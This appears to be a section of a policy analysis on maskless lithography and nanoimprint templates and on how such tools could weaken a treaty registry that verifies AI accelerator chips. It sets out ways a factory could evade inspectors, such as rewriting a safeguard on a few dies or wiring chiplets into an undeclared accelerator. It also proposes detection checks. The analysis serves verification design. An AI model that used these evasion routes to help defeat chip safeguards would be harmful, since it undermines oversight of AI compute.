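Multibeam has few publicly known customers. The American foundry SkyWater has one of its machines, and National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan has ordered another for delivery in 2027, according to Multibeam (2026). The university plans to use it in joint projects with Taiwanese chipmakers.

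Military factories may be the first to write several layers of a production chip without photomasks. In 2020 the US Department of Defense gave Multibeam a $38 million contract to develop mask-free wiring layers at 45 nanometres and above, according to Multibeam (2020). The company pointed out that trusted foundries make many kinds of chip in small numbers, so masks are a large part of their costs. Foreign inspectors would also find these production lines the hardest to enter.

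### Whether mask writers could write wafers

A government might consider putting wafers in multi-beam mask writers, which already draw extremely fine patterns. *MBMW-101* (Klein and Platzgummer, 2016) describes the first production model from IMS, which has 262,000 beams and covers 100 by 130 mm in less than ten hours. A 300 mm wafer has 5.4 times that area, so one layer would take about 54 hours at the same pace. The formula's estimate of 9.8 hours is too low, partly because computers have to feed data to all the beams.

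A mask-writing machine could not hold the wafers that leading factories use, because its stage is built for 6-inch masks and the wafers are 300 mm (about 12 inches) across. The lines it wrote would also be too coarse. A 30-nanometre line on a mask prints 7.5 nanometres wide on the wafer, but a line written directly on the wafer stays 30 nanometres wide.

IMS has considered building a wafer writer. In *Electron multibeam technology for mask and wafer writing*, Platzgummer, Klein and Loeschner (2013) report test exposures on 150 mm silicon wafers. They calculated that writing 100 wafers an hour would require a current of more than 2 milliamperes, over 2,000 times that of their mask writer. To reach it, a factory would need 50 to 100 miniature columns above each wafer and a group of 10 to 20 machines. They called this technically possible but very difficult, and concentrated on masks.

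IMS's business is still mask writing. *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026) describes an IMS mask writer with 590,000 beams and calls its speed critical for manufacturers such as Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC. A cheater who got hold of one would do better to make hidden masks with it than to write chips directly.

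### Using a beam for only a few layers

Direct writing becomes much more practical when a scanner prints most of the chip. Liu and colleagues propose printing a regular grid of parallel lines with ordinary masks, then using a beam to cut the lines in the right places. The cuts cover only 2.5–5% of the wafer. They calculated that 88 columns carrying 2.2 µA in total could process about five wafers an hour, or 2.5 for cuts 16 nanometres wide.

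Even one layer made without a mask can limit what a registry can verify. Stegemann gives the example of a 28-nanometre chip with about 50 masks and one mask-free layer, which holds the contents of the chip's permanent memory. A factory could change the program stored there within a day without ordering a mask. If that program started a treaty safeguard when the chip switched on, a registry could hold every mask, each matching its declared layout, and still not show whether the safeguard would run.

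Mapper also advertised direct writing as a way to keep design data out of mask shops. That protects a customer's secrets, but it removes an independent company whose records inspectors could have used.

The beam can draw a different pattern on every chip. In March 2018 Leti and Mapper announced a way to write a unique code into each chip by adding one step to a normal production process (Embedded Computing Design, *Leti and Mapper develop individualized chips with maskless lithography in CMOS process*, 2018). Multibeam offers a similar service called Secure Chip ID. Such codes might be useful for tracking accelerators under a treaty, but a factory could use the same machine to disable the safeguard in one chip out of 60.

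A change that a beam makes to only some dies would be harder to find by sampling than a change on a mask. If each field holds one die, a false mask alters every die on the wafer, so inspectors need to open only one die. If a beam has altered one die in 60, they need to open about 137 dies to have a 90% chance of finding an altered one.

Manufacturers may use direct writing in the packages of AI chips before they use it on the chips themselves. In July 2026 Multibeam signed a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for what NIST describes as "up to" $140 million to develop denser connections between chips, initially for AI and high-performance computing. Multibeam (2026) says the resulting systems could include hundreds of chiplets.

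A factory could turn registered chiplets into an undeclared accelerator by writing the wiring between them without a mask. Multibeam's machine can adjust the wiring for chips that sit slightly out of place, so two packages built to the same declared design might have slightly different wiring patterns. Inspectors would therefore have to compare which contacts the wires join rather than the wires' exact shapes.

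### Finding layers written by a beam

The registry should treat a direct-write file like a mask. The factory would register a commitment to the file before using it and name the design, layer and lot. If chips are supposed to differ, the entry would mark the area that may vary and give the rule for what goes there. Everything outside that area would have to match the approved layout.

Inspectors would need records from every machine that can draw a pattern, including those that don't use masks. If a beam replaces a mask, the lot's history will have a gap, such as 88 mask exposures for a chip that needs 89. If the beam adds a step instead, the history will include all 89 exposures, and inspectors would have to notice that the lot also visited another machine. Multibeam's system supports the standard messages that chip-making machines exchange with a factory's computer, so a sealed recorder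 on the network could capture its jobs too.

Inspectors can also use the formula for writing time to test those records. Beam current multiplied by exposure time gives the total charge, and dividing that by the dose gives the written area. Suppose a factory says it wrote only a 1 mm² serial number on each of 60 dies. At 20 µC/cm² and 0.27 µA, the beam would need at most 44 seconds. If it was on for 20 minutes, it could have written 27 times the declared area. A factory could falsify the log, but inspectors might notice the missing minutes in the lot's schedule.

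The chips themselves provide a separate check. A mask prints the same pattern in every field, so inspectors could photograph one layer of two dies from matching positions on a wafer and look for differences without needing the layout. If the factory had made the same secret change to every die, the two would match, and only a comparison with the registered layout would reveal the change. A layer written entirely by a beam should also lack the registered mask's repeating defects.

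None of these checks would work well if the machine were at another site. Inspectors should therefore count partly finished wafers when they leave a factory and when they return, and list every direct-write machine that can hold them.

### Nanoimprint templates

Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned plate, called a template, into soft resist. It doesn't need a projected image or an electron beam at the factory. LaPedus reports that Canon's machines can form features of 15 nanometres or less but have trouble aligning layers, so chipmakers mainly use them for niche products.

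A template is similar enough to a mask that the registry can record it in the same way. The treaty should define "mask" broadly enough to include templates. Otherwise a factory could use unregistered templates and still truthfully say that it owned no unregistered photomasks.

Templates would need a few extra rules. A template's pattern is the same size as the pattern on the wafer, so an inspection machine has to resolve details four times smaller than on an ordinary mask. Manufacturers can also press working copies from a master template. Making a secret copy this way would take no time on a mask writer, so the registry would have to cover the copying machines and link each copy to its master. Templates touch the resist and presumably wear out sooner than masks, so inspectors should expect a factory to own many copies.

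### Bulk production, prototypes and small changes

Making chips without photomasks is too slow to pose much threat of secret bulk production. A secret run of 100,000 accelerators a year, or about 2,780 wafers, would take 194,600 passes, or 22 an hour around the clock. At 100 µC/cm², a reasonable dose for the finest layers, a 1 µA electron beam would need about 220 years to complete them. A cheater could save time by printing most layers with masks, but would then have dozens of masks to hide.

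Inspectors should reassess maskless chipmaking if one machine can write two half-covered wafers an hour with dense features of 20 nanometres or less. About a dozen such machines could complete the production run in a year, and they might fit in one building. Each would need a beam current of roughly 20 µA at the assumed dose and much better alignment than Multibeam now offers. Multibeam's typical alignment error is up to 30% of a line's width.

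Prototypes are a moderate concern because they need little area. A 10 nA beam could write a 100 mm² die in about four days of exposure time, or an 800 mm² die in about 32 days, even at 100 µC/cm² and 70 passes. LaPedus mentions a laboratory machine that resolves features below 5 nanometres. Getting 70 layers to line up and work would be much harder than the exposure time suggests, but a well-equipped government laboratory might manage it for a few chips. Inspectors would lose some early warning, but the government would still need masks to produce the chip in quantity.

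Small changes to safeguards are the most serious threat, and current machines are fast enough to make them. Multibeam advertises up to 25 wafers an hour per chamber for chip identification, which requires very little writing. At that speed, one chamber could alter all 2,780 wafers in under five days. The 50-nanometre limit would prevent it from writing the densest layers, but the upper wiring is coarser, and changing one connection there might disable a safeguard. A treaty that relies on safeguards should therefore cover direct-write machines from the day it takes effect.
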